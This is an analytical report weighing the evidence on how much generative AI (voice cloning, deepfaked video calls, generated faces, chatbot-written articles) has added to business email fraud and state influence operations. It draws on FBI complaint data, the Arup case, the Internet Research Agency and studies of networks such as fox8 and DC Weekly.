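The fraudster usually starts by breaking into a mailbox or by sending email from an address that looks much like a real one. If he has broken into a mailbox, he can read the correspondence until a payment is due. He then writes as the supplier, executive or lawyer the victim expects to hear from, gives new bank details, and asks for speed or secrecy. Once the money arrives, he has to move it before a bank freezes it.

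The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes two linked cases. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri, about to complete a property purchase, got an email that appeared to come from the company handling the sale. It asked for more than $1.3 million, which the buyer sent to an account belonging to the victim of another scam. The criminals had told that victim to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, but the FBI got the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, aware of the freeze, warned the sender's bank, which recalled the money. The criminals had persuaded both victims to pay, but they seem to have been short of bank accounts to receive the money.

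The FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report* dates the first complaints to 2010, when American companies with suppliers in Asia described spoofed emails, intercepted faxes and phone calls that told them to pay their invoices into a different account. In 2013 fraudsters began to hack or imitate the email accounts of chief executives and finance chiefs, and by 2015 they were also posing as lawyers. They then started asking for employees' tax forms as well as money, according to the *2016 Internet Crime Report*. By 2019 they were requesting gift cards and getting payroll departments to redirect employees' wages, according to that year's report.

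These changes were mostly new pretexts rather than new technology. Yet the FBI has called the fraud "sophisticated" in its definitions since at least 2015, the habit that Collier and Clayton criticised.

The table shows what victims reported. Most of the figures come from the FBI's annual reports, including the *2022 Internet Crime Report* and the *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. The others are FBI figures cited by WeLiveSecurity (2018), SecurityWeek and Sophos.

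| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7,837 | $246 million | $31,000 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $360 million | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $676 million | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.30 billion | $64,000 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.78 billion | $75,000 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
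| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses grew about elevenfold between 2015 and 2022, as complaints nearly tripled and the average loss quadrupled. Voice cloning contributed little to this growth, because it only became cheap and easy for the public in about January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its service.

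Growth then slowed. Losses from business email compromise rose by 11% between 2022 and 2025, about the rate of American inflation. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI doubled in the same period, from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion. Business email compromise fell from about half of the total in 2019 to 27% in 2022 and 15% in 2025. Its losses grew fastest before the new tools arrived, so the figures don't show a boom caused by cloned voices.

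### Larger estimates

The FBI's figures leave out victims who never file a complaint. In 2015 and 2016 it cited an estimate that only 15% of American fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement. Other sources give much larger totals, but they usually measure something else.

Trend Micro, which sells email security, predicted in *FBI: BEC Losses in 2017 Shot Up to Over US$675 Million* (2018) that global losses from business email compromise (BEC) would exceed $9 billion in 2018. The FBI recorded $1.3 billion that year. The forecast would look reasonable if victims reported only 15% of their losses, since the true American figure would then be about $8.7 billion. However, the 15% covers fraud of every sort, and BEC is probably reported more often, because a company that has just wired away a large sum has good reason to call the FBI, which may be able to freeze the money.

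The FBI has also published larger totals. According to *$263 million in losses from Business Email Compromise*, by Cloudmark, another email security company, the FBI put losses between October 2013 and February 2016 at more than $2.3 billion, while losses in the complaints for 2014 and 2015 together come to about $470 million. Cloudmark explains that the larger total also draws on other criminal cases. Comparing one kind of figure with the other across years would show a sharp fall or rise in losses that never happened. The annual complaints are incomplete, but they are better for judging a trend because the FBI has collected them in a broadly similar way throughout.

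Even this series has inconsistencies. The 2015 report gives losses of $263 million in its text and $246 million in its table. It also counted a related fraud against individuals as a separate category, and the FBI later merged that category with business email compromise. These inconsistencies are too small to obscure an elevenfold rise.

### Cloned voices and faked meetings

The first widely reported use of a cloned voice came in 2019. Sophos describes how criminals faked the voice of a German company's chief executive and got the head of its British energy subsidiary to transfer $243,000.

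The evidence that AI was involved is thin. The story came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name its client. The account relied largely on the victim's recollection that the caller had his boss's slight German accent and way of speaking. No recording became public. A good mimic could have left the same impression, especially on someone who had no reason to doubt the call. The fraudsters may well have used AI, but the case is weak evidence of when fraudsters first used it.

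The best-known case involved a much larger sum. In early 2024 police in Hong Kong reported that a finance employee at a multinational company had paid HK$200 million, about $25 million, after a video call on which the other participants were fakes. The British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The police officer who described the case said he believed the fraudsters had taken existing footage and added AI-generated voices.

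This is better evidence than the 2019 case, because one mimic cannot appear as several colleagues at once, and the real colleagues could confirm that they had not been on the call. It is still unclear how much of the work AI did. The police said the figures on the screen hardly interacted with the employee, so the attackers might have used edited recordings for part of the deception.

The Arup case is also the clearest sign of uplift in any single fraud. The initial message, about a secret transaction, made the employee suspicious, but the video call overcame that suspicion. A fraud that relied on ordinary email would probably have failed at that point.

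In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, a finance director sent about $499,000 after a video call with people who looked like the company's executives. Police said the people on the call were deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for more money, and the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong froze nearly all of what had been sent. As in the Hong Kong case, the public evidence that AI produced the images comes from the police.

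Job interviews provide more direct evidence, although there the fraudster poses as an applicant, not an executive. The FBI describes interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the sound, or a cough was heard without the corresponding movement. Employers can see and record such faults. But the faults should disappear as the software improves, so this sort of evidence will become scarcer even if fakes become more common.

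The FBI does not mention AI in its own examples of business email compromise from 2025. Besides the Missouri and Oregon cases, it describes home buyers who wired $449,000 after an email impersonated their lawyers. The three transfers totaled about $7.7 million.

### What the FBI counts as AI fraud

The 2025 report, published in April 2026, was the first to count complaints that involve AI. The FBI received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, which made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The next table shows how the share varies between crimes.

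| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Impersonating government officials | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
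| All online crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence, whether or not the criminals used AI. Someone who lost money on a bogus trading platform that claimed to pick shares with AI would presumably count, even if people had written the whole sales pitch. This may inflate the figure for investment losses, which make up 71% of all AI-related losses.

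In other crimes the definition probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. Victims cannot report AI use they didn't notice, as the FBI points out about investment scams. Hao and colleagues estimate that at least 14% of the emails used in business email compromise are machine-written. If that share also held for the frauds reported in 2025, about 3,500 complaints would have involved machine-written email, 26 times the 135 that mentioned AI.

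Cloned voices are probably undercounted less than AI-written emails. Victims seldom wonder who or what drafted an email, but someone who recognised his boss's voice will want an explanation when the boss denies having called. The victim might still blame a human impostor.

The business email compromise cases that mentioned AI cost an average of $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. Fraudsters may save cloning for valuable targets, or victims may look harder for an explanation after a large loss. With only 135 cases, a few large losses could also account for the whole difference. A single loss on the scale of Arup's would have made up most of the $30 million total.

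The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well short of its totals, so the remainder may include a few more business cases. No earlier count exists for comparison. The 2026 figures should appear in spring 2027, but a rise could simply mean that more people had learned to suspect AI.

Some trade coverage goes well beyond these numbers. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* discusses business email compromise under the heading "voice cloning enters the kill chain" and describes AI as increasingly embedded in the fraud. The FBI is more cautious, writing that voice cloning can be used to request payments and that not all of the tactics involve AI. It doesn't say how many of the 135 complaints involved a voice rather than an email that the victim thought a chatbot had written.

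Faked executives may be better suited to investment scams than to payment fraud. The FBI describes fake endorsements in which AI-generated videos and voices imitate celebrities and company bosses. A fraudster can show one video of a famous executive to thousands of people, which suits a bulk attack in Herley's terms, but a clone of an unknown finance chief is useful only in a targeted attack on that person's own company. This would help explain why investment scams have far larger AI-related losses, though the loose definition could also account for much of the gap.

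### Extra losses or the same losses?

A cloned voice adds harm only if the fraud would otherwise have failed or brought in less. Let *L* be the reported losses from frauds that used AI, *k* the factor by which the reports understate them, and *r* the share that fraudsters would have stolen anyway. The extra loss is then

*k* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

For business email compromise in 2025, *L* is $30 million. If every report is accurate and none of these frauds would have worked without AI, the extra loss is $30 million, or 1% of the total. If the true losses were ten times as high and half of the frauds would have worked anyway, the extra loss is about $150 million, or 5%. It would reach a quarter of the total only with both a very large undercount and a low *r*, for example if 96% of the losses were missing from the reports and nearly all of the frauds depended on AI.

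There are good reasons to think *r* is high. Someone who gets a call from a supplier's accounts department or an unfamiliar lawyer has no known voice to compare with the caller's, so any fluent speaker can make the call. Fraudsters have made such calls since at least 2010. Cloning helps when the victim knows the person's voice, usually that of a boss or close colleague, and treats it as proof of identity. It doesn't help if the employee hangs up and calls back on a number the company already had, unless the fraudster also controls that phone line.

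Banks also limit the gains. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers, not all of them from business email compromise, and froze 58% of the money, down from 66% in 2024 and 79% in 2019. The FBI has noted a shift towards account takeovers, in which thieves may send money to 50 or more accounts at once. The decline therefore suggests that fraudsters can gain at least as much by moving money faster as by impersonating executives more convincingly, but it doesn't show that AI made stolen money harder to recover.

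Losses rose by 10%, or $276 million, between 2024 and 2025. Complaints rose by 16%, while the average loss fell by 5%. Complaints about online crime of all types rose by 17%, so most of the increase could reflect more reporting in general. To account for the whole rise, cloned voices would have had to cause about nine times the $30 million in losses that victims linked to AI, assuming AI caused none in 2024.

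Cloning may still have added to losses even though the trend is flat. Companies have spent years training staff and tightening payment checks, and losses might have fallen if fraudsters had been unable to adapt. The Arup case shows how cloning could have kept losses up, since an employee who rightly suspected fraud paid anyway. The same uncertainty applies to relay phishing.

Scams against families slightly support the view that voice cloning adds harm. The FBI reports that "distress" scams, in which the caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, caused over $5 million in losses in 2025. In 2024, it recorded 357 complaints and $2.7 million in losses for what it called emergency scams. The two labels may not cover the same cases, and the FBI was already warning about such calls in 2014. Even if cloning caused the entire increase, the reported losses are tiny beside the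 $929 million lost to romance and similar scams.

With better records, investigators could tell whether voice cloning adds to fraud losses or only replaces older methods. If it only replaces them, the share of frauds that include a call in a familiar voice should rise while total losses stay on trend. If it adds losses, they should rise most in companies that let staff approve payments when they recognise the caller, and hardly at all in companies that insist on calling back. Insurers probably hold the best data, because they ask clients about payment checks and investigate large claims. They could also record whether anyone kept the audio, so that an expert could examine it.

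Another test is to compare languages, because good voice cloning reached some before others. If this fraud rose in one language after another as the software became available, the pattern would be hard to explain by changes in reporting. Official figures still include too few cloned calls for either test to give a clear answer from the FBI's data alone. By the same figures, cloning is far from common in business email compromise, about three years after it became cheap and more than six years after the first reported case.

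## State propaganda before generative AI

Influence operations are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion. Their harm is hard to measure because people who change their minds seldom know exactly what changed them, whereas a company that pays a forged invoice eventually notices the missing money. But states ran these operations long before language models could write the material, so there is plenty of history to examine. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used newspapers and photocopied brochures to blame the United States for AIDS. About thirty years later, Russia's Internet Research Agency used social media to stir up American voters.

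### A planted letter and a two-year wait

On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, an outlet for Soviet KGB disinformation, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS in weapons experiments at Fort Detrick, an army site in Maryland. He warned that similar experiments in Pakistan could soon bring the disease to India. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the letter did not get the desired reaction, and the next attempt to spread the claim came two years later.

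Bulgarian archive documents, translated in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, date that second attempt to September 1985. On 7 September the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help persuade foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons research. As evidence it cited reports in the Indian press, referring to a letter it had planted there itself.

East Germany's security service, the Stasi, joined in and promised the Bulgarians a "scientific study", evidently a paper by Jakob Segal, a Soviet-East German biologist, and his wife Lilli. A brochure containing the paper circulated at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Zimbabwe in August and September 1986. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that the story had spread widely and that Segal's writings had gained "considerable resonance in African countries".

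The KGB's second attempt, in 1985, did better than its first, in 1983, although the KGB had the same newspapers and typewriters. By 1985 AIDS had spread to many more countries, which gave the story a larger audience. The KGB had also brought in allied intelligence services to repeat the claim, and soon had a named scientist to vouch for it. An influence operation can therefore take years to succeed for reasons unrelated to its tools.

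The evidence that the campaign succeeded comes largely from people with a reason to exaggerate. The 1987 telegram was a progress report to an ally whose help the KGB wanted. A Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal into the subject, while Segal always said he had started on his own. About 90% of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch have disappeared, so historians cannot settle which account is true. Other theories about an American government role in AIDS had appeared by 1983. The KGB's distinctive addition was Fort Detrick, and the historians use that name to trace the KGB's influence on later versions.

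Russian intelligence disclosed the KGB's role in 1992, but the Russian state outlet Sputnik cited Segal's theory again in 2018. The campaign may have cost lives. Research cited by the Wilson Center links belief in AIDS conspiracies in the United States and South Africa to risky sex and to avoiding tests and treatment. This is only a correlation, and people who distrust their government might avoid clinics anyway. The research also doesn't distinguish belief in the KGB's version from belief in other AIDS conspiracies.

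### Fake Americans in St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency registered as a Russian company in July 2013. The main sources on it are the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), and the second volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The indictment contains unproven accusations. The Senate report repeats some of them, but it also draws on social media companies' data and on press interviews with former agency employees, which broadly agree with the indictment.

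Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, funded the agency through his companies. It employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis and finance. Its US department, at times called the "translator project", existed by April 2014 and had more than 80 staff by July 2016. In June 2014 two employees toured at least nine American states to gather intelligence, after claiming in their visa applications that they were travelling for personal reasons.

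Staff at the agency produced propaganda in shifts. A former employee described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. Staff who posed as Americans worked hours that matched American time zones and had lists of American holidays.

The agency's operators usually built up a persona before using it. The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" attracted more than 216,000 followers, mostly by posting religious messages. On 1 November 2016, a week before the presidential election, it posted that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious posts. On Twitter, *Engaging with others* found that interacting with outside accounts was central to how the agency introduced new personas.

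By September 2016 the agency's monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. The budget covered all of Project Lakhta, which interfered in the American election but also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and other Europeans. In a later case the U.S. Department of Justice put the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018, or about $1.2 million a month.

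Writers for the American department probably accounted for little of the budget. Former employees said in 2015 that the English-language team could earn about $1,000 a month, so 80 people would have cost $80,000 a month, or 6% of the budget. Doubling their pay would raise the share to only 13%. Software that wrote every post would therefore not have saved the agency much money, though it might have let the same staff run more accounts.

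The agency spent even less on advertisements, about $100,000 over two years for nearly 3,400 on Facebook and Instagram. An estimated 11.4 million Americans saw at least one, but about a quarter of the advertisements reached nobody. The agency relied much more on unpaid material, including over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's content between 2015 and 2017, counting anyone who had at least one post appear in their feed, whether or not they read it.

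The table compares the two campaigns.

| | AIDS campaign | Internet Research Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Anonymous letter, July 1983 | American department, by April 2014 |
| Main push | 1985 to 1987 | 2016 and 2017 |
| False identity | An American scientist | American activists, Christians and others |
| Who spread it further | Allied secret services, newspapers, a biologist | Ordinary users and a few famous ones |
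| Exposure | Russian disclosure in 1992 | Press reports from June 2014, Facebook's disclosure in September 2017 |

Both campaigns attributed a message to a supposed American and relied on other people to repeat it. Social media mainly removed the need for a friendly editor to publish the message. It also let the agency's managers count likes, comments and followers, while the KGB could not measure newspaper readers' responses this way. The Russian campaign continued after journalists published leaked documents about the agency in June 2014, when its American department was only a few months old.

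### Counting countries and networks

Other governments took up organised manipulation of social media. The Oxford Internet Institute counted 28 countries with such activity in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019, according to a summary in Journal of Cyber Policy's *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019). *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) reported 81 for 2020.

A second series comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reports that the company had removed more than 200 covert networks since 2017. The networks came from 68 countries, and only about a third aimed solely at foreign audiences. Russia and Iran were the most common sources, followed by Mexico, where operators targeted people at home, sometimes in a single town (The Record, *Meta confirms covert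 online campaigns have gone global*, 2022). Some networks originated in democracies, including one from the United States that targeted other countries (Meta, 2022).

The Oxford series looks like the fast part of an S-shaped curve and the start of its flattening, but it records only what researchers found. The team searched news articles for words such as "bot" and "troll", then checked the results against other documents and with experts. After 2016, journalists were far more likely to investigate this kind of activity. The 2020 edition also drew on sources in eight languages, used articles that BBC Monitoring translated for eight more countries, and counted state-funded media as government agencies for the first time.

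Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. If 100 governments had run such campaigns every year from 2017 to 2020, and researchers had found 28% of them in the first year and 81% in the last, the published counts for those two years would match Oxford's. This is an extreme case, and some of the growth is surely real, but the series cannot show how much.

The University of Oxford's press release, *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021), exaggerated the result further by saying that researchers had found campaigns in each of the 81 countries they surveyed. The report itself presents the 81 as the countries where the team found evidence, which is a little over 40% of the world's countries.

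Meta's total also depends on how hard the company looked. It introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" only in 2017, so it has no count for earlier years. A list by Meta (2024) shows a single announcement for 2017 and nearly monthly reports in 2020 and 2021. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) gives 52 removals for 2021 and over 150 since 2017, which implies roughly 50 more in 2022. This steady rate could mean that the number of operations had levelled off, or that Meta's investigators could handle about 50 cases a year.

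The mix of targets changed more clearly. ABC7 Chicago's *Online deception campaigns on the rise, new Meta report shows* puts domestic campaigns at 37% of Meta's removals in 2019, a little over half in 2020 and 64% in 2021. Governments and parties may have started using the method on their own citizens, or Meta may have looked for foreign interference first and only later looked elsewhere. Dating each network by its first fake account instead of its removal would help to separate these explanations.

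The growth of a commercial market gives a rough date for when propaganda campaigns on social media became common. Bradshaw and colleagues found private firms running them for political clients in nine countries in 2017 and 48 in 2020. They identified more than 65 such firms since 2018, and their tally of spending on these contracts begins in 2009. The main platforms appeared in the mid-2000s, so the first documented purchases came perhaps three to five years later, and routine sale as a service came well over a decade later. The true lag may be much shorter, because the team began monitoring only in 2016.

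### Careful personas and cheap spam

Many later propaganda operations show less skill than earlier ones, which is evidence against steady improvement with practice. *Trends in Foreign Influence Efforts* (2019) judged other countries' campaigns less sophisticated than Russia's. Iran used similar strategies, but there was less evidence that its campaigns were coordinated with each other. Average skill can fall as a method spreads to more users, as with the copies of the Mirai botnet.

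Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that the analysis company Graphika named in 2019, took almost the opposite approach to "Army of Jesus". Its accounts posted large numbers of videos and comments attacking Hong Kong's protesters and critics of the Chinese government, mixed with scenery and other filler. Few accounts had a believable character, and most of their likes and comments came from one another. Platforms repeatedly removed the accounts, and the operators made more.

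In June 2020 Twitter removed another Chinese operation of this kind, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that boosted them. It reported that the core accounts had few followers and drew little engagement. In early 2021 Graphika found that Spamouflage had finally gained some traction, helped by Chinese diplomats who shared its posts.

Russia's operations varied just as much. Meta found some that posted spammy comments and others that invented media outlets and hired real journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, describes a Russian operation that ran alongside the Internet Research Agency. For six years it placed forged documents and fake accounts on 300 sites and platforms.

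Even the Internet Research Agency was less expert than its reputation suggests. The Senate report calls the Russian campaign sophisticated but also notes that the agency never used Facebook's tool for targeting ads at lists of specific people.

Ineffective propaganda operations may survive because propagandists face less market pressure than criminals do. A spammer whose messages sell nothing soon runs out of money, but a propaganda office can justify its budget by the number of posts it publishes, because its funder cannot easily see whether anyone changed their mind. If so, state propagandists might quickly adopt a tool that increases output, even when it does little to make them more effective.

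### Reach and effect

Researchers lack direct measures of persuasion, so they often measure how far an operation spreads. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo proposed six categories that investigators can apply as soon as they find an operation.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
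| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Most of Spamouflage's output before 2021 would fall in the lowest two categories, because it spread across platforms without reaching a real community. The Internet Research Agency reached at least category five, because prominent Americans, including the television host Sean Hannity, unknowingly engaged with its posts. It arguably reached category six, since Americans attended rallies it had organised.

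The scale measures spread, but a message can reach millions of people without persuading them. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested persuasion more directly. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds. From this sample, they estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election.

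Most of those people would have seen very few of the agency's posts, since 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

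The researchers then checked whether people with more exposure changed their views more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship for eight policy issues, ideology, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. The central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

The top of that range slightly exceeds Trump's margins in Michigan (about 0.2 points), Pennsylvania (0.7) and Wisconsin (0.77), and Clinton would have won the election if she had carried all three. The study therefore cannot strictly rule out an effect large enough to change the result. But the range applies to Twitter users, who were only about a fifth of American adults, so the shift in a whole state's vote would have been much smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice also noted in *Grand Jury Indicts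 Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* that the indictment did not allege that the charged conduct changed the outcome.

The study's evidence on heavy exposure is also limited, because it comes from about 15 people, or 1 percent of the sample, and probably most of them were Republicans. The researchers got the same result when they compared people who had seen any of the agency's posts with people who had seen none, which depends much less on those 15. However, they did not assign exposure at random, and they studied only Twitter. Facebook, Instagram and the hacked emails that Russian military intelligence released could have had different effects.

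Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign may also work through the reaction it provokes. The Internet Research Agency's activity led to congressional hearings, criminal charges and years of argument over whether Russia had decided the presidential election. Nimmo's scale would put an operation that triggers a policy response in its highest category, even if the operation changed no votes. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others. An operation that quietly targets a few officials could do serious harm and still be rated category one, the lowest.

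## AI-generated faces and text in influence operations

A fake account needs a face and something to post. Software could generate faces almost four years before ChatGPT made posts easy to generate, so generated faces provide a longer record of how influence operations adopt generative AI.

### Generated faces

In February 2019, a free website called This Person Does Not Exist began showing visitors a new, realistic portrait each time they refreshed the page (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*). The site used StyleGAN, a program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that trains two neural networks against each other, one to make images and one to tell them from real photographs. Operators who steal a photograph risk exposure because an investigator can find the original with a reverse image search, whereas a generated face has no original to find.

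The first known large-scale use came ten months later. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network centred on The BL, a US-based media company. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked the network to the American organisation Epoch Media Group and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Some of the fake accounts used generated portraits to pose as Americans, join Facebook groups and post The BL's material. Graphika and DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined part of the network and found dozens of generated faces.

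The network had 610 Facebook accounts, and about 55 million accounts followed at least one of its pages, most of them outside the United States. The AI-generated faces probably did little to attract those followers, because they helped fake accounts get into groups rather than promote pages, and the network had spent nearly $9.5 million on advertising.

Nimmo and Agranovich reported that more than two-thirds of the covert networks Meta removed between January and November 2022 included accounts with faces that were probably generated by software. The share of networks using such faces therefore passed the threshold of half of measured campaigns within 45 months of the website's opening. It may have done so earlier, because Meta saw a rapid rise from 2019 onwards.

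The share of networks that used generated faces doesn't show how many fake accounts had them, because a network counts even if only two of its accounts do. For example, if Meta removed 50 networks of 100 accounts each, 34 of them might have two accounts each with generated faces. Then 68% of the networks would have used generated faces, but only 68 of the 5,000 accounts, or 1.4%, would have had one.

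Two studies estimated how many Twitter accounts use AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Ricker and colleagues collected almost 15 million profile pictures from accounts that posted between 7 and 15 March 2023, and trained a detector on faces from the website. It flagged 7,723 of the pictures, or 0.052%. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, relied on the fact that these generators put the eyes in the same place in every picture. They estimated that 0.021% to 0.044% of 254,275 accounts active on 1 June 2023 used such faces, or around 10,000 active accounts a day. They treat this as a lower bound, since newer image generators may not place the eyes so consistently.

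Most Twitter accounts are genuine, so these shares are bound to be tiny. The data from Ricker and colleagues also allow a rough estimate for accounts that broke the rules. Nine months after the collection, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with generated faces and 5% of a random sample of the others. Applied to the whole collection, those rates imply about 4,000 suspended accounts with generated faces and about 750,000 without, so roughly one suspended account in 190 had a generated face. Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, and the detector could recognize only one website's style of face, so the share among covert political accounts could be much higher. But it would have to be over 100 times higher to match the two-thirds that Meta reported for networks.

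Many of the accounts with generated faces were not political. Yang and colleagues found them promoting scams, posting spam and reposting the same sources in bulk. The largest cluster Ricker and colleagues found had 1,579 accounts, nearly all created within five days. These accounts posted unconnected English words followed by a Chinese hashtag. The median account with a generated face had 60 followers, compared with 165 for other accounts.

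Nimmo and Agranovich also reported that the faces did not help networks evade Meta's enforcement, because its investigators look at how accounts behave, not at their photos. The faces may even have made detection easier. Nimmo told NPR that people who have looked at a few hundred generated portraits start to spot them, so a generated face gives investigators another reason to examine the account (Bond 2022, *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*).

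Meta could judge only the networks it caught, but Twitter's suspensions give Meta's conclusion some independent support. Yang and colleagues gathered 1,420 fake accounts with generated faces, including 1,066 that amplified the same few sources. By December 2023 Twitter had suspended all 1,066, but only 15% of the rest. All of the accounts had the same kind of face, so the difference in suspensions probably came from how they behaved.

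### Text from chatbots

Fake accounts were posting chatbot text within five months of ChatGPT's release. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found them by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. In a sample of 100 accounts that had posted the phrase, 76 probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, all registered in February 2023. The researchers then found 1,140 accounts that linked to those websites and named the network fox8, after one of the sites.

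The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so the network was closer to spam than to propaganda. The accounts averaged 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts. Many posted selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites, although anyone could download a generated face for free.

The fox8 operator exposed the network by carelessly leaving chatbot refusals in its posts, and software would not have caught the network. Botometer, a widely used tool for spotting automated accounts, classified almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. A detector that OpenAI offered at the time did fairly well on a test set in which half the accounts were fake, but when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. An operator who filtered out the refusals would have been very hard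 to find, so nobody can say what share of influence operations use chatbot text, although Meta could estimate this for generated faces.

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-linked operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the text stopped matching other websites and some articles included parts of the operators' instructions. One article ended with a note saying that it took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

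Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers cautiously used the site's busier months for comparison. They also report a wider range of topics, with their statistical measure rising from 0.29 to 0.45. But that measure averages the number of topics in each article, which is not quite the same as the number the site covered. The change of sources is better evidence, since the model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream reports a slant that the originals lacked.

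To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This matches an earlier experiment described by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, in which articles written by the model GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda on the same six topics.

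The model helped the operators produce more, but it did not replace expensive writers, because the operators had already been copying text almost for free. It mainly gave them text that a search engine could not trace to its source. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time, and they did not measure how many people read the site before and after the operators adopted the model.

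DC Weekly's best-known success was helping to spread an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. This success did not depend on how many articles the site published, though its everyday articles probably made such stories look like journalism. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, several similar ones appeared within months, so the main benefit of low-cost articles may have been that they made the site easy to replace.

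There is less evidence on video. Researchers following Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, found 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024 (about 19 a month) and 587 in the eight months to May 2025 (about 73 a month), according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The operators made most of the later items with AI tools, including hundreds of videos. The campaign drew millions of views, but view counts can include automated accounts and people scrolling past, so they don't show how many viewers were persuaded.

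### What operators wanted in 2026

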